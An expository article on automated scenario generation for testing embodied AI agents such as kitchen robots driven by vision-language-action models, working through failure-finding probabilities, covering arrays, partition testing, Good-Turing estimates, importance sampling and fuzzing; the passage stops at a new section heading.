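# Automated scenario generation for exposing failures in embodied AI agents

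## Scenarios, generators and failures: the basic ideas

Automated scenario generation is a testing method in which a program produces the situations that an AI system has to handle. It matters most for embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act through a real or simulated body, such as a robot, a vehicle or a game character. Unlike an ordinary program, which takes an input and returns an output, an embodied agent takes in a whole scene and then changes it. Its testers therefore have to supply scenes, and they need far more than anyone could write by hand. Software testers, game developers and roboticists have all built programs that generate scenes, and some now use language models to write them.

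The aim is to find failures before the agent goes into use. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, defines a failure as a system's inability to perform its required functions within specified performance requirements. Much of the difficulty in applying this definition is that nobody has written down the performance requirements for most of what a household robot does.

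### A robot, a cup and a cupboard

Suppose, for example, that a household robot with an arm, a gripper and a camera is told to "put the cup away" when a cup is on the kitchen counter. The robot's controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Simulators already include similar tasks. In one task from *FloAff-Kitchen* (2026), a benchmark in the kitchen simulator RoboCasa, the robot moves an object from the countertop into a cabinet. In another, it closes a double-door cabinet.

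A scenario is one complete test situation, made up of the scene, the task, the other actors and the starting conditions. In the cup example, it includes the floor plan, the cupboard and the state of its door, the cup's shape and position, the clutter around it, the lamp, perhaps a child who walks through, and the robot's starting pose. *AutonomyLens* (2026), which describes a test loop for autonomous systems, also lists "stressors", such as gusts of wind or leaves that hide a target. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues instead call the input a test case and use "scenario" for the resulting sequence of states. The first meaning suits a discussion of generators better, because a generator produces inputs. A rollout is one complete run of the agent in one scenario.

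The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that a test could use, and it grows quickly as more features vary. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, combined 50 floor plans with 50 styles of fixtures and surfaces into 2,500 kitchens. Adding ten kinds of cup, 20 places on the counter, two door states and three light levels gives three million scenarios. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *VLATest*, needed more than 580 hours of graphics-processor time for 78,604 simulated runs, or about 27 seconds each. At that rate, one processor would take about two and a half years to run each of the three million scenarios once. That count also uses coarse steps, such as only three light levels. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, describe a tabletop scene with 25 continuous numbers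 (object positions, camera, lamp, colours); ten settings for each would give 10^25 scenes.

The failure region is the part of this space in which the agent fails. It may be one patch, such as every scene with a closed cupboard, or many scattered ones, and it depends on the agent as much as on the kitchen. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in such spaces as often sparse and clustered. But "sparse" doesn't fit the models well in the paper's own random scenes, where the task was simply to pick up one object and the VLA GR00T-N1.6 failed 35.6% of the time and OpenVLA-7b 95.3%. Clustering matters more, because a search can only home in on failures that lie near one another.

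The region also has no sharp boundary, because a VLA may succeed on one try and fail on another in the same scenario. Zhao and colleagues therefore assign each scenario a failure rate, the expected share of rollouts that end without success. They estimate it from four rollouts, so the estimate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

A generator is any program or model that produces scenarios, each with some probability. These probabilities form its scenario distribution. Suppose one generator closes the cupboard in half of its scenes and another does so in one scene out of a thousand. A robot whose only fault is that it cannot open doors would fail about half the time under the first and about once in a thousand scenes under the second, even though the scenario space is the same. A generator that never closes the cupboard will never reveal this failure. For other generators, testers can use probability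 theory to estimate how many scenes they need before the failure turns up.

### The test loop

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) reports that many practitioners generate scenarios, simulate them, and then analyse the results. Dividing this process into six steps instead of three makes it easier to see where something goes wrong.

The loop starts when the generator produces a scenario, say a blue mug at the back of the counter, a closed cupboard and evening light. The scenario is then checked for validity, which means that it is physically possible and its task can be solved. A mug can't sit halfway inside the counter, and a robot can't put it away in a cupboard with no room left. Wang and colleagues wrote a list of impossible pairs by hand (an apple will not rest on a ball or fit inside a Coke can) and kept objects a minimum distance apart, so that no task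 was complete before it began. Zhao and colleagues repair scenes instead of discarding them. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the generator has put the two far apart, an optimiser makes the smallest change that brings them close together. Without a good check, testers run into what Li and colleagues call false rejection, where they blame a vehicle for a crash that no vehicle with the same brakes could have avoided. A check that is too strict throws out hard scenes that a better robot could solve.

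The VLA then converts the instruction and the first camera image into tokens, which are small units of data. From these it predicts more tokens, which encode an action by specifying how far to move the gripper, how to turn it, and whether to close it. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the run reaches its step limit.

The oracle is the rule or model that decides whether a run counts as a failure. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, explains the problem with a function that checks for leap years. The function returns "false" for 1900, which is correct because 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, but the oracle needs some source for this knowledge. For the mug, a simulator can report coordinates, so "inside the cupboard and at rest" is easy to check. But if the robot swept a glass off the counter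 on the way, the run would still pass under that rule, and the broken glass would be missing from the failure statistics.

An oracle can also be too easy to satisfy, which leads to false acceptance. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without changing speed, so the test can't distinguish careful driving from reckless driving. Similarly, a kitchen robot that always makes the same reaching motion would pass a test in which the mug happens to stand in its path.

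The fifth step is to record the scenario, the run and the verdict. Developers need the exact settings to replay a failure after a repair, and these records are the only information a search can use. The last step is to choose the next scenario. The agent's behaviour influences this choice in closed-loop generation but not in open-loop generation.

### Five ways to produce scenarios

A person can design the scenario by hand. VLA developers have typically done this, using what Wang and colleagues describe as a limited set of hand-crafted scenes. Chur and colleagues mention a project that used six typical scenarios to evaluate a robot that assembles kits of parts. Such scenes are realistic and their purpose is clear, but they are few and include only the problems their designer thought of.

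With random or procedural rules, a program randomly makes the choices a designer would otherwise make. Wang and colleagues' generator draws target objects from a database, rejects pairs that make no sense, and gives each object a random position and orientation. It can then add objects unrelated to the task, change the lighting and move the camera. It produced 18,604 scenes for four tasks. People still write the rules, and any condition without a rule, such as a door, stays the same in every scene.

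Systematic enumeration works through a list of conditions and their values. For example, the door can be open, ajar or closed, the light can be bright, dim or dark, the mug can be at the front, in the middle or at the back, and the clutter can be absent, moderate or heavy. Testing all combinations takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 scenarios. Testers who only want every *pair* of values from different conditions to occur together at least once need just nine. But nine scenarios can cover at most nine of the 27 combinations of any three conditions, so they may well miss a failure that occurs only when the door is closed, the light is dim and the mug is at the back.

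Search guided by results uses earlier runs to choose later ones. Kanwal and colleagues begin with scenes as different as possible from those already run. Once they have both successes and failures, they train a small statistical model to predict failure from a scene's description, draw a batch of candidates, and run the most unfamiliar one predicted to cause a failure. Other searches imitate evolution. In Chur and colleagues' example of a restaurant robot, floor plans in which the robot collides or gets stuck score higher and guide the next round. Such a search can produce many near-copies of one failure. Quality diversity search, which Zhao and colleagues use, counters this by keeping the best example found in each cell of a grid of features.

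The fifth way is to ask a language model. Nasiriany and colleagues prompted models for a list of kitchen activities, kept 60 of them, and then asked for task blueprints with the objects, fixtures and sequence of skills. The researchers wrote the code for the tasks, and the floor plans came from 50 real homes on a property website, so the models supplied the tasks but not the rooms. With this method, nobody has to write rules such as "mugs belong in cupboards". But models also write unrealistic object relationships and infeasible constraints, according to Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*. *AutonomyLens* therefore treats a model's draft as a proposal for validation and review.

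### How a language model samples text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (here a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

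So a language model that writes scenes is a generator with a scenario distribution. Its probabilities come from training and shift with the prompt, whereas a person sets the probabilities in a random sampler.

Users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T* the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, a model might give "open" 90%, "closed" 8% and "ajar" 2% after "the cupboard door is" (invented figures). At *T* = 2 these become about 69%, 21% and 10%, while at *T* = 0.5 "open" rises to about 99% and "closed" falls below 1%. Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less even but doesn't change their order.

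A model that has described 99 kitchens in 99 separate requests also has no access to them in the hundredth unless someone includes them in the prompt. Generative models can return the same few outputs repeatedly, a tendency known as mode collapse. The extent to which language models do this has to be measured.

### Game levels as test cases

Procedural content generation is the automated production of parts of a video game. In *The Quest for Content*, Zamorano, Cetina and Sarro (2023) count vegetation, terrain, levels, puzzles and even rules as content. Traditional methods, such as noise functions and grammars, generate content without evaluating it. Machine-learning methods imitate existing content. Search-based methods score each candidate and keep, discard or recombine it, and the score can come from having an artificial player play the level. Testing an agent uses the same setup, except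 that the level stays fixed and the player is scored.

A game level and a robot scene can both serve as test cases because they have the same parts. Chur and colleagues list these as a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. A platform game has a starting point, obstacles and enemies, an exit, and a rule for winning. A kitchen scene has the robot's pose, the furniture and the instruction, and an end state with the mug in the cupboard. Either is invalid if the task cannot be completed, for example because the level's exit is unreachable or the cupboard is already full. The two differ in that the game's rules are exact, while a simulated kitchen only approximates friction and sensor noise. Also, when an artificial player gets stuck, the fault may lie in the game rather than the player.

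### Coverage, diversity and the number of failures

Coverage is the share of a defined list of conditions, cells or paths that a set of tests has exercised. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) explains that testers use it to select inputs and decide when to stop. Diversity is how different the scenarios in a set are from one another, measured by a stated distance. A set can easily be high on one measure and low on the other, though people often treat them as the same.

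Suppose a generator produces 500 kitchens in which every mug, wall and worktop has a different colour, but the cupboard door is always open. The set is extremely diverse if the distance between scenes is measured by colour. If the list to be covered contains three door states, however, the set covers only one third of it, and a robot that cannot open a door may pass every test. Three scenes that differ only in the state of the door would cover the whole list but have hardly any diversity. Both measures therefore depend on which list and which distance are chosen. Kanwal and colleagues measure distance between the objects, positions and orientations in two scenes. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the VLA's internal activations at the start of a run, so a change to the scene counts only to the extent that it changes those activations.

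Neither measure is a count of failures. Chur and colleagues warn that coverage does not guarantee the detection of defects. Zheng and colleagues report that neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a neural network's internal units a test set activates, correlates only weakly with the discovery of defects, and they favour lists of objects, spatial relations and interactions. The experiment of Kanwal and colleagues puts numbers on the gap. They gave each method 200 scenes and repeated the exercise ten times; these are the averages for GR00T-N1.6:

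| How the next scene was chosen | Runs that failed | Position coverage, all runs | Position coverage, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.6% | about 86% | 78.2% |
| For diversity alone | 36.5% | about 86% | 79.9% |
| For diversity and predicted failure | 65.3% | about 86% | 83.0% |

The three methods had similar coverage of positions on the desk, and selecting for diversity alone raised the failure rate by less than one percentage point. Using prediction nearly doubled the number of failures, from about 71 to about 131 in 200 scenes. But the share of positions with a failure rose by only 4.8 percentage points over random choice, so many of the extra failures probably repeat problems that random scenes had already exposed. The experiment covers only one task and seven objects, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it shows that the three quantities can change separately.

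A high failure count is also easy to misread. Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped" from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes changed, not the model. The lower figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the robot would succeed in a real kitchen.

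## What probability theory says about finding failures with a generator

A few formulas show how much the choice of generator matters. Let *p* be the probability that one scene from the generator makes the robot fail. If the robot always fails in some scenes and never in the rest, *p* is the probability that the generator produces a scene where it fails. If the robot fails only some of the time in a given scene, *p* is the average failure rate across scenes, weighted by how often the generator produces each one.

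### The wait for a failure

Suppose the generator draws every scene independently from the same distribution. A single test then misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ tests}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Let *W* be the average number of tests needed to see the first failure. The tester runs one test, and with probability 1 − *p* it passes and the wait starts again. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. This average is a poor guide to planning, though, because when *p* is small, 1/*p* tests give only about a 63% chance of seeing the failure. A 95% chance takes about 3/*p* tests.

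The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure probability *p* when no test fails. For 300 tests, setting (1 − *p*)^300 equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.01, so if the true failure probability were above 1%, all 300 would pass less than 5% of the time. In general, *n* tests without a failure put *p* below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, cites work from 1934 and 1983 for such bounds and notes that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million scenes, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

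Such a bound holds only for the generator that supplied the tests, because *p* changes with the scenario distribution.

Most robots have more than one fault, and *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) derives the expected total severity of the faults that *k* tests miss. If a scene exposes fault *j* with probability *q_j*, the tester multiplies (1 − *q_j*)^*k* by the fault's severity and adds up the results for all faults. Overlap between the failure regions doesn't change the total. A robot might have five faults that each show up in one scene out of 16, and five more that each show up in one out of 2,500. A hundred tests would then give around 30 failing runs and still miss 4.8 of the ten faults on average.

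### A scene with five factors

Suppose a kitchen scene has five factors (cupboard door, light, cup position, cup material and clutter) with four values each. That makes 4^5 = 1,024 scenes. The robot fails whenever the door is closed and the room is dark, and succeeds otherwise. The other three factors can take any value, so it fails in 4^3 = 64 scenes, or one in 16.

A generator that picks every value equally often has *p* = 1/16 and needs 47 tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A generator that closes the door 2% of the time and darkens the room 2% of the time, independently, has *p* = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and needs about 7,500 tests. At 27 seconds per run, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first generator needs 21 minutes of computing and the second needs 56 hours. A third approach uses a fixed list of 16 scenes that contains every pair of values.

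| Source of scenes | Chance of failure per scene | Average wait | Tests for a 95% chance | Chance within 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generator | 6.25% | 16 | 47 | 64% |
| Skewed generator | 0.04% | 2,500 | about 7,500 | 0.6% |
| List with every pair | – | – | 16 at most | 100% |

The generator's low chance of finding the failure here is due mostly to its skew rather than its randomness. With 16 tests, replacing the skewed generator with a uniform one raises that chance from 0.6% to 64%, and using the carefully built list raises it to 100%. Even 1,024 draws from the skewed generator, as many as there are scenes, would miss the failure about two times in three.

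The figure of 0.0004 also depends on the door and the light being independent. If the generator tends to open the cupboard in the few dark kitchens it produces, *p* falls below 0.0004, even though each value still appears 2% of the time. A tester who checked the door and the light separately would not notice the drop.

### Covering arrays

The list in the example is a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* factors appears at least once. Testers call *t* the strength of the array. The *t*-way coverage of any set of tests is the share of these combinations that it contains.

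Two factors with four values each have 16 combinations, so an array of strength two needs at least 16 tests, and here 16 are enough. Each cell in the grid below is one test. Its row gives the door, its column the light, and its three digits the position, clutter and material.

| | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Door 1** | 111 | 234 | 342 | 423 |
| **Door 2** | 222 | 143 | 431 | 314 |
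| **Door 3** | 333 | 412 | 124 | 241 |
| **Door 4** | 444 | 321 | 213 | 132 |

Every door state appears with every light exactly once. The same holds for any other two factors. For example, position 4 appears with clutter 2 only once, in the top right corner. A fault that depends on two of the five factors must therefore show up, even if the tester doesn't know which two. The tester would need at least 64 tests to be certain of catching faults that depend on three factors.

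Covering every combination of *t* factors with *v* values each takes at least *v*^*t* tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. The device has 10^20 possible settings, but covering every combination of four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and perhaps 20,000 in practice. The number of tests in an array grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so adding a factor requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising the strength *t* requires many.

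The method is practical only if real faults involve few factors. Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and his colleagues compared evidence from several kinds of software:

- For recalled medical devices, tests of all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions.
- In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
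- For a large NASA data system, NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the breakdown of the failures. A single value triggered 67%, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%.

The same guide warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they include only faults that somebody found and could explain. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures may well be the hardest to describe.

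It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for neural networks. In ordinary code, an interaction fault often sits behind nested conditions, such as "if pressure is below 10" and then "if volume is above 300", but a VLA has no such lines of code. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, recognises that a network's behaviour depends on connections formed from data and calls its assurance an unsolved problem. It still recommends covering all combinations of five to seven factors. It attributes one fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. But the number of factors counted after a crash depends on which ones the analyst includes, and one crash can't establish an upper limit on how many factors a failure may involve.

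Continuous factors cause a more practical problem, because testers have to divide each range into classes and assume that the robot behaves alike throughout each class. Suppose the robot fails only when a lamp is between 31 and 33 degrees, and the tester represents the class from 0 to 45 degrees by a lamp at 20. The complete array then misses the failure. Using forty classes per factor instead of four would help, but it would raise the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs from 16 to 1,600. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method called GUARD that divides continuous parameters with a statistical model instead of fixed classes.

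Kuhn and colleagues add that arrays may work less well where the order of events matters, as it does for a robot that has already knocked over a glass. In the example, the tests are certain to find the failure only if the robot fails every time it works in the dark with the door closed. If it fails in half of those attempts, it has an even chance of passing the one test with that pair.

### Partition testing against random testing

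A covering array divides the scenario space in many overlapping ways. Testers can also divide it just once, for instance by the state of the door, and draw a few scenes at random from each cell. This is called partition testing, and software researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether it works better than drawing at random from the whole space. Duran and Ntafos, and later Hamlet and Taylor, were among those who doubted that it does.

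The answer depends on where the dividing lines run and how the tester shares out the tests. In the five-factor kitchen, with 16 tests and uniform draws within each cell, the results are:

| Division of the scenes | Tests | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 from anywhere | 64% |
| By material of the cup | 4 per material | 64% |
| By door | 4 per door state | 68% |
| By door and light | 1 per combination | 100% |
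| Closed door against the rest | 8 and 8 | 90% |
| Open door against the rest | 8 and 8 | 50% |

Dividing the scenes by the cup's material doesn't change the chance of finding a failure, because failures are equally common in every cell. Dividing them by the door puts all the failures into one cell, where the robot fails in a quarter of the scenes, and four tests there find a failure with probability 1 − (3/4)^4, or 68%. This is a small improvement for the effort. The improvement is large only when the scenes are divided by both factors that cause the failure, and testers rarely know these factors beforehand.

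There is a guarantee of sorts. Let cell *i* hold a share π_*i* of the scene probability, let the robot fail in it at the rate θ_*i*, and let the tester give each cell its proportional share of the *n* tests. Then

$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n\pi_i} \;\le\; \Big(1-\sum_i \pi_i\theta_i\Big)^n$$

The left side is the chance that the divided tests miss every failure, and the right side is the same chance for random tests. So a proportional division never does worse than random testing, and its advantage grows as failure rates differ more between cells. This is not guaranteed when the shares are not proportional. In the last row of the table, the tester runs half the tests on scenes with open doors, which are a quarter of the space and contain no failures, and does worse than random testing.

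Dividing helps more when the generator is skewed. Suppose the tester sets the door state by hand, requests four scenes for each state, and lets the generator choose the light. The chance of a failure in 16 tests rises from 0.6% to 7.8%, even though dark rooms remain rare.

A written requirement can sometimes be used to divide scenarios into groups. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) splits formal driving rules into all the distinct situations in which a rule applies, and it matched the coverage of the best rival method with a sixth of the simulations. This advantage in coverage may not extend to finding failures. If a driving agent fails equally often in all those situations, dividing scenarios this way finds no more failures than choosing them at random.

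### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

According to Böhme (2018) in *STADS*, Hamlet and Taylor argued that testers who find no fault cannot report with any confidence that none exists, however long they test. Böhme responds with an idea from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the catch contains information about the species that are still missing. If many species have been caught only once, many more probably remain uncaught.

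The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. Let *n* be the number of draws and *f*₁ the number of singletons, which are species that have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next draw belongs to a new species is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why by shuffling the *n* draws and looking at the last one. It reveals a new species only if that species appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true for *f*₁ of the *n* draws, so the chance is *f*₁/*n*. The next draw has nearly the same chance of revealing a new species.

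Böhme applied this to fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with many generated inputs. The fuzzer AFL ran on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, and each path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were 447 singletons, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it was about 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crash, and a new crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is no higher than these figures.

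The simple count needs a correction when one test shows many things at once, as a kitchen scene does. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a first test that runs through 23 pieces of code. All 23 are singletons, so dividing by one test gives an impossible probability of 23. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, which reduced the median error to a fifth in their experiments. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* uses an algorithm that searches for an estimator to suit each sample. These estimators had a smaller error than Good-Turing in over 93% of runs with at least as many samples as classes.

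None of these refinements covers inputs that the generator cannot produce. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files and its ways of altering them. In the five-factor kitchen, each of the 1,024 scenes can be counted as a species. After 500 tests, a generator that produces only 40 of them, each equally often, has shown all 40 many times. It has almost certainly left no singletons, so the estimated chance that the next test shows a new scene is zero. A generator that draws uniformly from all 1,024 has shown about 396 different scenes, about 307 of them only once, and its estimate is 61%.

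A tester who stopped when the estimate got low would stop using the narrow generator, which has left 96% of the scenario space untouched, and keep using the other, which has covered ten times as much of the space. The estimate is correct for both generators, but it measures how much each has yet to produce, which a tester could easily mistake for how much of the scenario space remains.

### What adaptive search does to the estimate

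The formulas so far assume that every test comes from the same distribution. This is not true of a search that uses earlier results to choose later tests. AFL, for example, keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, so it moves towards errors that it was very unlikely to reach at the start. Early tests therefore understate what later tests can find.

In 2018 Böhme reported that the estimates held up reasonably well for AFL despite this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk in an adaptive campaign, and that an engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer. These estimates have proved hard to correct. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was at least 100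 times too low on every program, and the other two were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. Underestimates are more dangerous because they can lead engineers to put an unsafe system into use, while overestimates waste computing time.

Kanwal and colleagues' search for robot failures also shifted its distribution of scenes as it learned, so the share of its runs that failed doesn't estimate any fixed *p*. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply when such a search finds no failures. Testers who want both discoveries and a failure rate can split their budget, using the search to find failures and a separate set of independent draws from a fixed generator to estimate the rate.

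### Turning found failures into a failure rate

Sometimes testers can get a failure rate from a skewed generator after all. Let *g*(*s*) be the probability that the generator produces scene *s*, *r*(*s*) the probability that the robot meets it in real use, and *F*(*s*) the robot's failure rate in it. The failure rate in real use is then

$$\sum_s r(s)\,F(s) \;=\; \sum_s g(s)\,\frac{r(s)}{g(s)}\,F(s)$$

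The right side is an average over the generator's scenes. To estimate it, the tester draws scenes from the generator, counts each failure as *r*(*s*)/*g*(*s*) instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of tests. This technique is called importance sampling.

Reweighting is most useful when the generator produces failures more often than real life does. Suppose closed doors and dark rooms coincide in only 0.04% of real tasks but in 6.25% of the uniform generator's scenes. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.0004/0.0625 = 0.0064. A thousand tests give about 62 failures and an estimate of the true 0.04% with a typical error of about 12% of that value. Tests drawn from real life would need about 167,000 runs for the same precision.

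The method works badly in the opposite direction. Suppose real scenes are uniform and the generator is skewed, so that each failure counts as 156. Two out of three batches of a thousand tests contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. A batch with one failure gives 15.6%. No batch of that size can come near the true value of 6.25%, although the estimates average to it over many batches.

If the generator can never produce a particular failing scene, the estimated failure rate is wrong even on average. The scene's weight would require division by zero, but the scene is never sampled, so its weight is never computed. The estimate omits that scene's share of the failure rate, and nothing in the results shows the omission.

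An unknown *g* is a separate problem, particularly for language models. A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the probability of one text. But a vast number of wordings can produce the same kitchen, and the kitchen's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. If a program then repairs invalid scenes, as Zhao and colleagues' optimiser does, several drafts may also end up as the same scene.

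Testers can get around this by generating many scenes without running the robot and counting how often each combination of door and light appears. This works for common combinations, but in the example the combination that matters would appear about four times in 10,000 scenes, so its weight could easily be off by half.

The tester also needs *r*. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that a claim to detect 99.9999% of people on railway tracks refers to an expected operating environment. A railway can at least estimate how many people to expect on its tracks over a given number of operating hours. For the kitchen robot, someone would have to find out how often people ask it to put a cup away in the dark with the cupboard closed.

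## Controlled experiments in software testing

The kitchen figures in these calculations were invented, but software testers can run the same kind of comparison experimentally by planting a fault in a program, giving two generators the same computing time, and seeing which one finds it. Many programs can also be tested thousands of times per second, far faster than a robot simulator allows, so much of the controlled evidence about generators comes from ordinary software.

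### Coverage-guided fuzzing

AFL, the fuzzer in Böhme's experiment, and its successor AFL++ choose which inputs to keep by looking at the code that each input reaches. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, describe the loop in AFL++ roughly as follows:

1. AFL++ adds small probes to the program under test, which record the branches that each run takes.
2. It picks an input from a queue. At the start the queue holds only a few sample files, or seeds.
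3. It mutates the input, for example by flipping bits, changing numbers or inserting words from a dictionary.
4. It runs the program on the result and saves any input that causes a crash or a hang.
5. If the run reached new code, the input joins the queue and gets priority in later rounds. Then the loop starts again.

Suppose a program reads four characters and crashes on "DARK". It checks the letters one at a time, each in its own branch. A character has 256 possible values, so a random input has one chance in 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, of causing the crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from "0000" and change one random character to a random value. The chance of getting "D000" is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. The fuzzer keeps that input because it passes the first check and reaches new code. Finding "DA00" from there takes another 1,024 attempts on average, and the whole word takes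 about 4,100 if the fuzzer always mutates its newest input. At the 3,000 runs per second that Lu and colleagues cite for AFL++, this takes under two seconds, while random guessing takes over two weeks on average.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four letters at once, because no partial match reaches new code. (AFL++'s cmplog mode avoids this problem by looking at the values the program compares.) A search for robot failures has the same difficulty if the robot fails only when the door is closed and the room is dark, and neither condition alone changes its behaviour.

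### Property-based testing

A fuzzer usually counts only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that returns a wrong answer passes. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that the output must satisfy for every valid input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for a counterexample. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, the best-known such tool, for the programming language Haskell.

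A function that inserts a number into a sorted list must leave the list sorted. Suppose the function fails only for lists of five or more numbers. The tool picks a length from zero to nine with equal probability, fills the list with different random numbers, and discards the list if it isn't sorted, since the rule covers only sorted lists.

Half of the lists the generator draws have at least five numbers. A random list of *n* different numbers is sorted with probability 1/*n*!, so only one in 120 lists of five passes the check for sorted order. Of all the lists that pass, 74% contain one number or none, and only 0.4% contain five or more. A hundred passing lists have about a 31% chance of including at least one long enough to show the fault.

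Sorting each list after drawing it brings the share of long lists back to one half. Claessen and Hughes let testers write their own generators for this reason, and also let them see what kinds of input the tests contained.

Scene generators with a validity check can go wrong in the same way. If random placement often makes crowded counters impossible, discarding invalid scenes leaves mostly empty counters. A tester who read only the generator's settings would not notice, because they would still specify plenty of clutter. Repairing a scene, as Zhao and colleagues do, is closer to sorting the list, though repairs also change the scenario distribution.

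### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing is designed to spread tests out. At each step, the program draws *k* random candidates, finds the earlier test nearest to each one, and runs the candidate whose nearest earlier test is farthest away. Suppose the robot has already reached for mugs at 10 and 80 centimetres along the counter, and the candidates are 15, 45 and 95. Their nearest earlier tests are 5, 35 and 15 centimetres away, so the program tests 45. Spreading tests out makes sense if failures occupy connected regions, because a failure is then less likely right next to a test that passed.

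Earlier experiments suggested that adaptive random testing could double the chance that a test exposes a failure. Arcuri and Briand disputed its value in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (2011). They used a program that classifies triangles, with a planted fault that about 1.5 of every 100,000 inputs triggered. According to *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024), adaptive and plain random testing needed similar numbers of tests to find the fault, with no statistically significant difference. But adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes on average, while plain random testing took 10.3 milliseconds.

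Nearly all of that time went into measuring distances. For *n* tests with *k* candidates each, the program calculates about *kn*²/2 distances, or about 22 billion when *n* is 66,000 and *k* is 10.

Arcuri and Briand argued that earlier studies had reached favourable conclusions because they used few programs and unrealistically common failures, and because they counted tests instead of measuring time. They did find an advantage when the budget was only 15 to 50 tests, although the chance of finding the fault remained low. They also proved that the advantage shrinks as failures become more common.

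The objection about computing time mostly doesn't apply to simulated robots. Arcuri and Briand calculated that in their example, even if the method doubled the chance of a failure, a test would have to take 165,000 times as long as one distance calculation before the method was worthwhile. They thought this very unlikely. For a simulated robot it is quite likely, because a run takes 27 seconds and comparing two lists of object positions might take a microsecond, a ratio of 27 million. Their point about common failures still applies, since failures were common in Kanwal and colleagues' robot scenes and choosing scenes for diversity alone barely increased the number of failures.

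Others have tried to reduce the computation this method needs. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) uses an approximate search for the nearest earlier test. Biagiola and colleagues replace pairwise distances with a running count of short sequences. For example, after the inputs "aba", "abb" and "bc", the pair "ab" has a count of two, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" have one each. The program then picks the candidate that would give the counts the highest entropy, which favors a wide and even spread of pairs. The number of calculations grows in proportion to the number of tests instead of its square.

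In six web applications, where the targets were parts of the applications' functionality, this version covered on average four times as many unique targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as the version with distances. The evidence on faults comes from a simulation with one altered function that recognises palindromes. In that simulation, this version was 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely as random testing to expose faults that rarely cause a failure.

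### Comparing fuzzers fairly

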